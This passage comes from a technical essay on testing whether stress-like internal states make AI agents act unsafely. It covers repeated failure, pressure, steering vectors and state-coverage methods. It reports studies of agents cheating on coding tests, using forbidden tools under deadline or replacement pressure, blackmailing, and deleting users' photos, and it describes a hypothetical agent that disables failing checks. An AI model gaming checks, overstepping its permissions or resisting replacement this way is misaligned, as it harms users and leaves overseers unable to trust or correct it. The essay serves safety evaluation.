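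Repeated rejection, even when polite, can sharply increase the frustration a model expresses. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models various questions, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected their answers over several turns. Another model scored each reply for expressed frustration, from 0 to 10. In the longest test, the user simply said seven times that the answer was wrong and asked the model to try again. The average score of Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Over 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of at least 5, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

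The length of the history mattered. On ordinary user prompts, no model scored 5 or more before the third turn, so a two-turn test would have missed every such score. The scores measure what the models wrote, and the experiment gave them little opportunity to do harm. Soligo and colleagues mention Gemini Flash refusing to continue as an early sign that such states might affect actions. An evaluator could use their method to produce visible distress but would need a separate task to test whether that distress is dangerous.

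Testers can also write the history themselves instead of running the agent through it. Soligo and colleagues cut off highly frustrated replies partway through, paraphrased them and had several models continue them. This makes it easy to start many runs from the same point, but a model may respond differently to words it wouldn't have written.

### When to make the test request

The evaluator doesn't know in advance how many failures are enough to bring the state about, so it makes sense to test after, say, 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each test should use a separate copy of the agent, because a test can change the state it measures.

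With the maintenance agent, a failing check counts as another failure. Suppose an evaluator alternates between causing a failure and presenting a failing check, all in one run. By the fourth check, the agent has been through seven failures, four caused by the evaluator and three from earlier checks, and it disables the check. The evaluator would conclude that four failures are enough to make the agent dangerous, but it actually takes six.

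Some copies should also do unrelated work between the experience and the request. If the effect fades during that work, the evaluator learns how long the state lasts. If the effect returns when the agent goes back to the original task, the agent may be rebuilding its state from the earlier text.

An evaluator who finds no effect should check whether the history changed the agent's state. Otherwise, they might conclude that the agent behaves well under strain when it was never strained. A frustration score or a reading from inside the model can help, as long as the evaluator takes it from a copy of the agent that doesn't get the test request.

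### How many runs to make

Harmful actions are usually rare, so a test needs many runs. To detect a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a rise from 2 percent to 10 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.0064, or about 134 runs per condition. A slightly stricter version gives 138, so 140 is a reasonable target. The evaluator would then expect about 3 harmful actions after the neutral history and 14 after the adverse one.

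Comparing five experiences with one neutral history gives five chances for a false alarm. If the evaluator compensates by allowing only a 1 percent risk of a false alarm in each comparison, the target rises to about 205 runs per condition, or 1,230 across all six conditions.

These runs shouldn't all use the same script. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how easily pressure makes small language models fail on facts, using an original script and twelve new wordings by two writers. On average, the new wordings produced failure rates 13 to 29 percentage points lower than the original, depending on the model. For one model, the failure rates for individual wordings ranged from 22.2 points below the original's to 8.3 points above. A thousand runs with one script would precisely estimate that script's effect, which could be far from the effect of pressure in general.

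### What failure and pressure have done so far

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether repeated failure makes coding agents cheat. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. Allowing several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent. This small rise isn't clear evidence of a changed state, because more attempts also give an agent more chances to find a way to cheat.

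Other changes had much larger effects. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loose instructions and 1 percent with strict ones. On a harder set, also with strict instructions, giving it a way to stop and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54 to 9 percent. An evaluator therefore has to keep the instructions and the options for stopping or asking for help the same across histories.

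Cheating remains common in newer models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to cheat, even in an environment the researchers had hardened against it. If a fresh agent already cheats most of the time, failures can't raise the rate much, so the evaluator should choose tasks on which a fresh agent rarely cheats.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect of pressure. It gave twelve models simulated jobs with a safe tool and a forbidden one, and explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so only the forbidden one could finish the job. Each agent received up to twelve messages of rising pressure about one theme, such as a deadline or the agent's own replacement. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 percent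 with it.

The two conditions weren't equally long, however. An agent had up to 12 turns without pressure, but up to 156 in the full sequence, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted as misuse. If an agent has probability q of misusing the tool at each of 13 levels (one without pressure and twelve with it), its chance of doing so at least once is 1 − (1 − q)¹³. The last column below applies this formula to each model's rate without pressure:

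| Model | Misuse without pressure | Misuse over the full sequence | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

The last column is an upper limit, because repeated chances add less when misuse is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded its limit, so its rate of misuse must have risen during the run. For the others, extra opportunities alone could explain the increase. A better control would keep the same number of turns and tool errors but replace the pressure messages with neutral ones, such as requests for a progress update.

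The messages probably did matter for some of the other models. Over 90 percent of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a pressure message. But this timing suggests a reaction to the latest message more than a state that built up over many. Misuse also rose when the messages offered the agent more influence and when they said a violation would probably go unnoticed, which suggests something other than distress.

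*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a direction in each of three models' activations that represents a task going badly. The reading along this direction rose as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible coding tasks it rose over the turns before a model cheated. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the reading separated runs that ended in cheating from honest successes, but not from honest failures. Repeated failure may therefore be a good way to bring this state about, while something else determines whether the model then cheats.

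### Raising the pressure and lowering it again

To look for hysteresis, an evaluator can raise the pressure in steps and then lower it through the same steps, testing a copy of the agent at each level in both directions. For the maintenance agent, the evaluator could raise the share of steps that fail from 0 to 25, 50 and 75 percent, then lower it the same way. The agent enters its bad mode at 75 percent on the way up and leaves it at 25 percent on the way down. At 50 percent, where failures and successes alternate, it reports failing checks on the way up but disables them on the way down.

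Any slow state lags behind events and will still be high just after the pressure drops, so a difference between the two directions doesn't by itself establish hysteresis. To distinguish hysteresis from lag, the evaluator can hold each level for longer. A difference caused by lag will shrink, but with hysteresis the maintenance agent would keep disabling checks at 50 percent indefinitely. With a language model, the downward half also follows more text than the upward half, so some upward runs need neutral filler to match the length.

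In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven small open models under pressure from a user. The user argued for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, at first weakly and then insistently, and finally asked the model to ignore the earlier arguments and answer from the facts. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer with its probability in a clean conversation. On one set of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the wrong answers an average probability of 0.091 in clean conversations, 0.925 under pressure and 0.726 after the request to ignore it. On another set, the 7-billion-parameter version recovered almost completely, from 0.926 under pressure to 0.107 after the request, compared with 0.096 in clean conversations.

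This experiment went from full pressure to none in a single step, so it measured what remained afterwards and didn't compare behavior at the same pressure level as pressure rose and fell. It also showed that the effect was stored in the conversation history. Across fourteen combinations of model and question set, deleting the earlier conversation restored clean behavior in all fourteen, while asking the model to ignore the pressure restored it in only two. Telling an agent to forget the last test therefore doesn't reliably reset it. In five combinations with large effects, the excess probability was 0.462 with the full history and 0.278 after Shnaidman removed all but the mildest pressure. It fell to almost zero only when all of the pressure was gone.

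Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found a similar incomplete recovery in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025). Traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported, and mindfulness exercises then lowered it, but not to its starting level. The study measured the model's reports about itself, which may not match its actions. According to a University of Zurich announcement, open questions include the effects on performance and what happens in longer conversations.

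Some hysteresis is desirable. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose concern about a simulated patient stays high through brief improvements, while a simpler version often relaxes too soon. An evaluator should test such an agent with both brief and long reductions in pressure, because staying alert is sensible after one good reading but may not be after a full recovery.

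### Negative emotions that reduce unsafe answers

Distress can make an agent less dangerous. In *ESC*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added emotional expressions to harmful requests and measured how often five older models that take both images and text complied. Unsafe answers fell in all five, by between 7.2 and 26.4 percentage points.

Negative emotions generally had the larger effect. The model LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 71.6 percent of the plain requests, 53.0 percent of those with calm, positive emotions, and 35.1 percent of those with subdued, negative ones. Similarly, Claude blackmailed more often when Sofroniew and colleagues made it less nervous. Negative states may make some models more careful, so an evaluator who tests only whether distress causes harm could miss harm caused by removing it.

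This experiment put the emotion and the request in the same prompt, so it doesn't show what a long, unpleasant history would do. The emotion was also the user's, and a model might refuse a distressed person because the person seems at risk, without entering any distressed state itself. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so the evaluator should add harmless ones to see whether the model has become more careful or just less helpful.

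### What else the history tells the agent

The main objection to all these experiments is that a history also contains facts and apparent instructions. *DailySafe* (2026) shows how much one fact can affect a model's response. In one case, a driver wants to enter a garage with a clearance of 2.10 meters. The final request is always the same, but an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 meters. Across 60 such cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan 17.2 percent of the time when the earlier message implied a risk and 85.0 percent when it didn't. This 68-point difference can be explained without a mood, because the model usually took the earlier message into account.

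Each experience an evaluator might use carries information of this kind, and each calls for a different control:

| Experience | What else it tells the agent | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure | The honest method may not work | Failures with a tool that the next task doesn't use |
| Criticism | The user wants a different answer | Equally harsh criticism of something irrelevant, such as spelling |
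| Deadline | Slow, safe options may take too long | A deadline that leaves plenty of time for the safe option |
| Threat of replacement | The agent could gain something by resisting | News that the company will replace a different agent |
| Success and praise | The agent's judgment is reliable | Praise for work unrelated to the next task |

Shnaidman used several such controls. Neutral conversations of similar length had almost no effect. When the user insisted on the correct answer, the models mostly gave it, so insistence alone didn't cause errors. The wrong answer's probability rose by 0.303 after user pressure, but by only 0.046 to 0.165 when the answer appeared in the conversation without a user arguing for it, so pressure had an effect beyond mentioning the answer. But the models moved towards the particular answer the user wanted, which looks more like deference than a general state.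 To find a general state, the evaluator would have to test decisions the user had expressed no view on.

A control can also remove the state along with the information. Suppose the maintenance agent has failed six times to install a printer driver, and the evaluator wants to show the agent that the fault is fixed. Three successful installations would be good evidence, but they would also bring the agent's strain below 0.4 and end the bad mode. A better comparison gives two copies of the agent the same report of the six failures, when only one of them made the failed attempts.

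That works for the maintenance agent because only real failures change its strain. For an ordinary language model, both the report and the experience are text in its context, so a different internal state requires different words. Careful controls can keep the difference in meaning small, but the evaluator has to intervene inside the model to change the state while keeping every word the same.

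## Setting the state directly and comparing the actions

An evaluator with access to an agent's internals can set its hidden state directly instead of producing it through a history of events. They keep the input fixed, try a series of values for the state, and record how often the agent takes each action at each value. This gives a curve for each action, showing its probability π(a | x, z) for one input x as the state z changes. But the evaluator may set a state the agent would never enter by itself.

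### Setting a variable in a program

For the maintenance agent, an engineer can set the strain to 0, present a failing check, record the response, and repeat with 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. Each value takes one run because the agent is deterministic. The sweep would find even a harmful mode that began at a strain of 0.95, without needing a long series of failures to raise the strain that high. It can miss a harmful range narrower than 0.05, but not a wider one.

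Strain is only half of this agent's state, so the engineer has to sweep it once from each mode:

| Strain | Response starting in the normal mode | Response starting in the bad mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | reports the check | reports it |
| 0.5 | reports it | disables it |
| 0.6 | reports it | disables it |
| 0.8 | disables it | disables it |

An engineer who swept only a fresh agent would conclude that strains of 0.5 and 0.6 are safe.

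The table assumes that the program updates the mode as soon as the engineer changes the strain. If the program updated the mode only at the end of a step, a fresh agent set to 0.8 would still be in the normal mode when the check failed, and would report the failure. The sweep would then show good behavior at every strain, but only because it tested combinations of strain and mode that never occur in use.

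The engineer also has to choose between setting the strain once and holding it constant. A strain of 0.8 falls to 0.41 after three successes, so a long task might end before the harm appears. Holding the strain at 0.8 gives the harm more time to appear. But an agent that has just succeeded at twenty steps could never have a strain of 0.8, because its update rule would have lowered it.

When the rule for updating the strain is explicit, the engineer can calculate which values are reachable. Starting from rest, the strain first exceeds s after ln(1 − s) / ln 0.8 consecutive failures, rounded up, so it takes 14 failures to exceed 0.95 and 21 to exceed 0.99. No sequence of events can raise the strain above 1, so harm that appeared only at 1.5 would be an artifact of the test.

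### A sweep of three moods

A language model has no strain variable that an evaluator can set directly, so the evaluator steers the model instead. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, using a method they call E-STEER. They kept the prompt the same and steered Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, along valence, arousal and dominance, each on a scale from −10 to 10.

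The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find what to change. This is a small network that converts a model's activations into a list of features, most of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each feature tends to represent something recognizable. For each of the three scales, the researchers gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels, picked the 50 features that differed most, and kept those that differed consistently.

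Let h be the activations at the steered layer, ‖h‖ their length, and u the direction of length 1 in which the chosen features push them. For one scale, the steered activations are in effect

h′ = h + α × (δ / 10) × ‖h‖ × u,

where δ is the mood value and α sets the overall strength. If α is 1, a valence of −3 adds a vector three tenths as long as the activations themselves. (The printed formula includes the sign of δ twice, which would make −3 and +3 identical. Their reported effects differ, so the program presumably uses the sign once.)

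On a set of harmful requests called HarmBench, the probability of a harmful, biased or made-up answer was 52.7 percent lower at a valence of −3 than at 0. The study generally reports relative changes, so this could mean a fall from 20 percent to about 9.5 percent, for example. An arousal of −3 lowered the risk by 21.7 percent. High dominance lowered it most, by 68.3 percent on average. The reduction was largest at +6, but at that setting the model often gave only a generic statement that it couldn't answer.

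On reasoning, coding and mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell along all three scales. The researchers also built an agent from a planner, a decider that judges plans and picks the final answer, and an executor that carries the plans out. The best setting depended on the part:

| Measure | Best valence | Best arousal | Best dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: share of plans that could be executed | −3 | −3 | positive |
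| Decider: picks the answer with the highest execution confidence | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Whole agent: tasks completed | −3 | +3 | +3 |

The planner produced 33.2 percent more valid plans at a valence of −3 than at 0, while the decider chose answers best at +3. The executor changed least, since it mostly runs tools. An evaluator who varied the valence of only one part could therefore be wrong about the others and about the agent as a whole.

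These agent experiments measured competence rather than harm, but one result suggests how a mood could indirectly cause harm. At an arousal of +3, the decider asked for a new plan 46 percent less often than at 0. If the planner had proposed something dangerous, a decider in that state might have been less likely to send it back.

GPT-OSS-20B showed similar trends, but its output became unstable at valence and dominance values of −9 and +9. Highly excited or confident states could also bypass its safeguards, whereas high dominance had made Qwen safer.

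### What two extreme settings would miss

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action 2 percent of the time at the state's lowest setting, 30 percent in the middle and 2 percent at the highest. An evaluator who tested only the two ends would conclude that the state has no effect. Such a pattern is plausible because many harmful actions require competence. If the agent's planning breaks down at both ends of the scale, as it did in E-STEER, its harmful plans will tend to fail there too. Claude's blackmail rate followed a similar curve when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it towards "angry".

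Testing only two extremes can also give the wrong idea of the agent's normal behavior. Sun, Yan and colleagues measured how often a Llama model agreed with a user's opinion on questions about language technology. It agreed 91 percent of the time when steered to a valence strength of −0.30 and 85 percent at +0.30. A straight line between those points would put the unsteered model at 88 percent, but it agreed 97 percent of the time.

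Some curves do rise or fall steadily. In the same study, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 93.5 percent at an arousal strength of −0.30 to 86.5 percent without steering and 59.5 percent at +0.30. But an evaluator can't know this without testing intermediate strengths.

Testing intermediate values on several scales takes many runs. Seven values on each of three scales, changing one scale at a time, makes 19 settings, because the three sweeps share the neutral point. At 140 runs per setting, the number recommended in the previous section for detecting a rise from 2 to 10 percent, that is 2,660 runs. Testing every combination would take 343 settings and 48,020 runs. Changing one scale at a time is a reasonable start, but it can miss a harm that appears only when two scales change together, just as a sweep of strain from the normal mode misses half of the maintenance agent's behavior.

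### A vector for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) report the most striking steering results so far. They wrote 100 sentences about five kinds of pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, and 100 control sentences about topics such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. In each of 25 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on the control sentences from the average on the pain sentences. When one sentence of each type was compared, the pain sentence scored higher along this direction 93 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

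They then steered models with this vector and gave them a choice between two buttons. First they had to fine-tune the models, which were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the originals kept replying that an AI doesn't experience pain. For comparison, they also steered with a random direction of the same length, a fear vector and a sadness vector. This table shows how often the model chose the destructive button. It refers to the 32-billion-parameter model except where marked:

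| Destructive button and its alternative | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| The same choice, 72-billion-parameter model | 0% | 11% | 22% | 54% | 51% |
| Delete another model, or do nothing | 0% | 21% | 10% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete itself, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
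| Delete itself, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

Pain steering raised the rate of destructive choices from 0–5 percent to 51–94 percent. The fear vector had a much smaller effect, so unpleasant emotions don't all raise the rate this much. Sadness had about as much effect as pain in the larger model, and had far less only when the alternative was to turn on a lamp.

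A model that pressed buttons at random would choose the destructive one half the time. The larger model's rate of 51 percent is therefore no evidence that it preferred to delete the photos, although it is a serious failure for a model that never deleted them without steering. Random pressing can't explain the rates of 83 to 94 percent.

### From relief to disrupted harm avoidance

In the experiment, the harmful button deleted the photos and came with a promise to relieve the model's pain. The 32-billion-parameter model chose it 54.7 percent of the time under pain steering, 15.3 percent under random steering and never when unsteered. The first version of the paper, dated September 12, 2026, interpreted the choices as attempts to escape pain.

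The researchers also varied whether pressing the button actually switched the steering off. The model pressed the photo-deleting button again in 23.8 percent of later choices after real relief, compared with 93.6 percent after fake relief. This resembled the way an animal stops taking a painkiller once it works.

Follow-up experiments had undermined this interpretation by the second version, dated September 24. When the researchers removed the promise of relief, the model deleted the photos more often, in 75 percent of trials. The gap between fake and real relief was also nearly as large under a random direction (52 points) as under the pain vector (58 points). Switching off any strong steering made the model behave more normally, so the gap wasn't evidence of relief from pain.

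A model that seeks relief should also choose it when it has no harmful side effect. Given a choice between a harmless relief button and a switch that did nothing, the unsteered model pressed the relief button 86.4 percent of the time, the randomly steered model 80.7 percent, and the pain-steered model only 55.7 percent. In another test, the researchers gave a different model, OLMo-2, a tool that would remove the steering, without explaining what it did. OLMo-2 used the tool on 2 to 5 percent of turns under the pain vector and 7 to 9 percent under a random vector.

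The October version concludes that the pain vector disrupts the harm avoidance that models learn in training, and it finds no sign that they seek relief. It cites *Steering, not relief-seeking*, in which Allchin and colleagues independently replicated and extended the two-button experiment and reached the same conclusion. That agreement makes the reversal less likely to depend on one team's choices, but it doesn't settle what the vector represents. Some press coverage didn't reflect the October version's conclusion. Four days after the date on the second version, the technology site New Atlas published an article by McRae (2026), *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away*.

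The steered model chose to delete the photos rather than the spam 94 percent of the time, which disrupted harm avoidance doesn't fully explain either. A model that had only stopped avoiding harm should choose each about half the time. The vector may make the model favor whichever option involves something painful. That would fit with pain steering hardly changing how often the model lied or agreed with a false claim, since those options describe nothing painful. An evaluator could test this by describing the same deletion in flat technical language.

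The new interpretation also changes what an evaluator should look for. An agent that harms people for relief might be safe once it has a harmless way to end its distress. The later results give no reason to expect this of pain-steered models, which were less likely than unsteered models to take relief that had no downside.

### Whether the vector captures the state

To conclude from a steering experiment that an agent is dangerous in a certain state, an evaluator has to show that the steering vector captures that state, that the agent could reach the state at the same strength without steering, and that the effect doesn't come from general damage to the model.

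Steering with a vector can change more than the intended behavior. Buchan (2026) steered a Llama model with a vector meant to make it less sycophantic. The model agreed less with users' mistaken opinions, but it also agreed less with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test that included only mistaken opinions would have missed the second effect. An evaluator should therefore test cases where the intended state and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior, as Tagliabue and colleagues did for pain and sadness with the lamp.

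The measured similarity between two vectors can depend on how researchers build them. The pain and fear vectors have a similarity of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But the researchers built the pain vector by subtracting control sentences that include fear, which pushes the two vectors apart. When they subtracted neutral sentences to build both vectors, the similarity rose to 0.58. The similarity between pain and general negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Because the low similarities depend on the choice of control sentences, the behavioral controls are better evidence that pain steering has a distinctive effect.

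The evaluator can also check whether the vector responds to the right situations when nobody is steering the model. In 420 scripted conversations, the reading on the pain vector was above average when a user gaslit, insulted or repeatedly rejected the model, and below average when the user described their own suffering. Averaged word vectors of the kind Barenholtz used distinguished the original pain sentences from the controls fairly well but didn't reproduce this difference, so the reading depends on more than which words appear. Threats of shutdown raised the fear reading more than the pain reading, so an evaluator studying how an agent reacts to replacement would need a different vector.

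Sun, Li and colleagues tested E-STEER by replacing the chosen features with random ones. Accuracy on a logic test varied along the valence scale by 34.1 percent of its average with the chosen features and by 3.4 percent with the random ones. This shows that the choice of features matters, but not that they represent valence. The emotional tone of the model's stories did follow the settings closely, but the program that scored the tone was much less reliable for arousal and dominance than for valence.

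If a state causes an agent to misbehave after a run of failures, removing the matching vector should also reduce the misbehavior. Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain vector while users were hostile to the models, and saw no clear change in 24 of the 25 models. This is weak evidence against the vector, because the models showed little distress to begin with. An evaluator would learn more by finding a history that makes the agent misbehave and replaying it with the vector removed.

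### Whether the agent could reach that strength

Even when a steering vector captures the right state, adding too much of it can push the state too far. If h is the agent's activations and v is the steering direction, with length 1, the agent's reading is h·v, and adding c × v to the activations raises the reading by c. The evaluator can record the reading across many ordinary and stressful histories and use the highest one as a limit. Suppose the reading is normally 2 and reaches 5 after the worst run of failures tested. The evaluator could justify setting c as high as 3. Setting c to 12 would raise the reading to 14, far above the highest value observed.

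E-STEER's scale doesn't include this check. It sets the push in proportion to the length of the activations, so a valence of −3 means the same relative push on every task. That push might produce a state the model often enters without steering, or one it never enters.

The pain experiments probably steered the models very strongly. When the researchers studied how steering changed the models' writing, they chose a layer where the vector at strength 1 was about 0.6 times as long as the activations. If the button task used the same scaling, its steering was roughly twelve times as strong, relative to the activations, as the 0.05 that Sofroniew and colleagues used to raise Claude's blackmail rate. The comparison is rough because the models and the steered layers differ.

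At half the strength used in the button task, most choices stayed close to the unsteered ones, and the rate at which the model deleted itself rose only from 5 to 15 percent. The researchers also tried to bring the state about without injecting anything, and found no harmful choices in 560 trials. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 percent. So the experiments establish that the vector can cause destructive choices, but not yet that a hostile user could. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that deleting a family's photos is an extreme option, and that milder harms and longer conversations need testing.

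Even when the reading is within the natural range, the rest of the state may also be unnatural. Steering usually adds the same vector at every step, whereas Claude's "desperate" reading rose and fell as it worked. A steered model may also be calm except along one direction, like the maintenance agent with a strain of 0.8 and its mode still set to normal. The best check is to find a history that produces the same reading and compare the agent's actions after that history with its actions under steering. If they match, the evaluator can use steering as a shortcut for many further tests, but if they differ, steering has probably produced a different state.

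### Whether steering simply damages the model

Any large enough change to a model's activations will disrupt it, and a disrupted model may do harmful things for reasons unrelated to emotion. The simplest check is to count garbled replies. Sun, Yan and colleagues got their sharp drop in refusals by raising arousal at their maximum steering strength, 0.45. At that strength, steering arousal up or down also made 29 to 71 percent of the model's output abnormal, depending on the test. At strengths up to 0.20, less than 2 percent was abnormal and the model followed instructions about as well as it did without steering, so effects in that range are more trustworthy.

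Evaluators also have to test random directions in every experiment, because their effect varies. In the study by Sun, Yan and colleagues, nine random directions left refusals within about 3 percentage points of normal. In the button task, a random direction raised the rate at which the model deleted another model from 0 to 21 percent, and the rate at which it carried out a harmful request from 9 to 41 percent. Steering toward pain raised the harmful-request rate to 60 percent and steering toward sadness raised it to 58, so much of this effect comes from strong steering of any kind.

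Pain steering left the 32-billion-parameter model's factual recall intact, which rules out a general collapse. But weighing two options is harder than recalling a fact, so that ability could fail first. The model's choices changed with the order of the buttons, which suggests that this ability had begun to fail. At the strength used in the experiment, the model chose deleting the photos over doing nothing 95 percent of the time when the delete button came first. The average over both orders was 75 percent, so the rate must have been about 55 percent when the delete button came second. At one and a half times that strength, the pattern reversed, and the model chose deletion 40 percent of the time when the delete button came first and 71 percent when it came second.

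After the 72-billion-parameter model made its first choices, the researchers swapped the descriptions of the two buttons and told the model so. In 80.6 percent of trials, it kept pressing the button with the same name, even though that button now did something else. The two smaller models switched buttons to follow the description almost as often.

Tagliabue and colleagues accept that steering may overload the models' decision-making. To test for this, an evaluator could add equally complicated choices that involve no harm, such as which of two files to compress when only one is large. If the steered agent still chose sensibly whichever option was listed first, overload would be a poor explanation for its destructive choices.

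## Measuring how much of the state space has been tested

An evaluator who can bring an agent into a chosen state still has to decide which states to test and when to stop. Coverage, the share of a list of items, such as states, that the tests exercise, can help with both decisions. Its value depends heavily on what the evaluator puts on the list.

### Modes, transitions and inputs

State coverage, the least demanding measure, counts the states that the tests visit. Transition coverage counts moves between states, including moves from a state back to itself. A third measure counts combinations of state and input, so full coverage requires running every input in every state.

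For the maintenance agent, an evaluator could list two modes (normal and bad) and four transitions (staying normal, turning bad, staying bad and returning to normal). If each step is a check that passes or fails, the evaluator could also list four combinations of mode and input.

| Checks from a fresh start | Modes | Transitions | Mode and input combinations | Does the agent disable a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
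| 6 fail | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | no |
| 6 fail, 3 pass | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | no |
| 1 passes, 7 fail, 1 passes | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | yes |

An evaluator needs both measures. The second run takes every transition but misses the fault, because every check the agent meets in its bad mode passes. The third run finds the fault but never brings the agent back to normal, so it couldn't reveal an agent that never leaves its bad mode.

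Some published standards are looser than this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how well language models write tests for state machines, counts a test suite as successful if it covers at least 70 percent of transitions or 85 percent of states. Six failing checks would meet that standard for the maintenance agent, even though the agent never receives an input while in its bad mode.

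All three measures also leave out modes that the evaluator doesn't know about. If the agent had a second harmful mode above a strain of 0.95, the third run would still score four out of four. Full coverage of a list is therefore weaker evidence than passing a test suite that is complete for a fault domain, which rules out every faulty system within stated limits.

### Nine tests for 81 combinations

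An agent's behavior may depend on several state variables together. Suppose an agent tracks its strain, urgency, confidence and focus, and an evaluator wants to test each at a low, medium and high level. That makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. At 140 runs each, as in the earlier examples, testing them all would take 11,340 runs.

Combinatorial testing uses a smaller set of tests, called a covering array, that includes every combination of values for any two variables, or any three, and so on. For four variables with three levels each, nine tests can cover every pair. MIT's *Robust System Design*, a set of course materials, lists the standard array of this size as L9. One version is:

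| Test | Strain | Urgency | Confidence | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | medium | medium | high |
| 3 | low | high | high | medium |
| 4 | medium | low | medium | medium |
| 5 | medium | medium | high | low |
| 6 | medium | high | low | high |
| 7 | high | low | high | high |
| 8 | high | medium | low | medium |
| 9 | high | high | medium | low |

For any two variables, the tests include each of the nine combinations of values exactly once. There are six ways to choose two variables, so the tests cover all 54 pairs of values.

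But an agent that deletes its logs only when strain is high, urgency is high and confidence is low would pass all nine tests, because strain and urgency are both high only in test 9, where confidence is medium. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, so they would miss two thirds of the faults that need three particular values. Covering all 108 takes at least 27 tests, and 27 well-chosen ones are enough.

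*TestifAI* (2026) explains that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few interacting factors. There is good evidence for this in conventional software. *Combinatorial testing*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors trigger most failures, that three or more trigger progressively fewer, and that no known failure has needed more than six. Testing only pairs of factors would miss some failures, such as a medical device error that involved four conditions at once, one of them being that 31 days had elapsed. NIST considers tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason. For a system with only four variables of three values each, that means running all 81 possible tests.

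An affect-like state may fit this pattern less well, because many small influences can add up. Suppose low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, and the agent behaves dangerously when its four values total at least 7. Only five of the 81 combinations reach that total, and none of the nine tests includes one, since their highest total is 6.

The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator divides the state into variables. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests that vary both images and text. If an evaluator combined strain, urgency and confidence into a single variable with 27 values and kept focus as a second variable, covering every pair would take all 81 tests. A report of "100 percent pairwise coverage" could therefore mean nine tests or 81.

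In *SeqTG* (2026), two widely used tools needed about 40 percent of their tests to cover the final 10 percent of pairs, across 100 randomly generated configurations. An evaluator might reasonably stop early to save money, but should then list the remaining pairs in case one of them looks dangerous.

### Dividing a continuous state into cells

A state variable such as strain can take any value between 0 and 1. To count its states, an evaluator has to divide the range into cells, for example low, medium and high, and treat all the values in a cell as one state.

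Cell size can greatly change the coverage figure. Suppose a fresh maintenance agent fails five times in a row. Its strain rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488, 0.590 and 0.672, and the agent stays in the normal mode throughout.

| Number of equal cells | Cells this run visits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% |

Large cells can hide a change in behavior. With five cells, the visit to 0.672 counts the whole range from 0.6 to 0.8 as tested, although the bad mode begins at 0.7. Smaller cells make this less likely, but there are soon too many to test. Ten cells on each of the three scales of valence, arousal and dominance make 1,000 cells, and a hundred on each make a million.

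As a compromise, an evaluator can start with large cells and test two distant points in each. If the agent behaves differently at the two points, the evaluator splits the cell and repeats the test in each part. This finds the threshold at 0.7 without dividing the whole range finely, but it can miss a narrow harmful range between two safe points. Strain values between 0.4 and 0.7 also need a separate cell for each mode.

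### Coverage of a recurrent network

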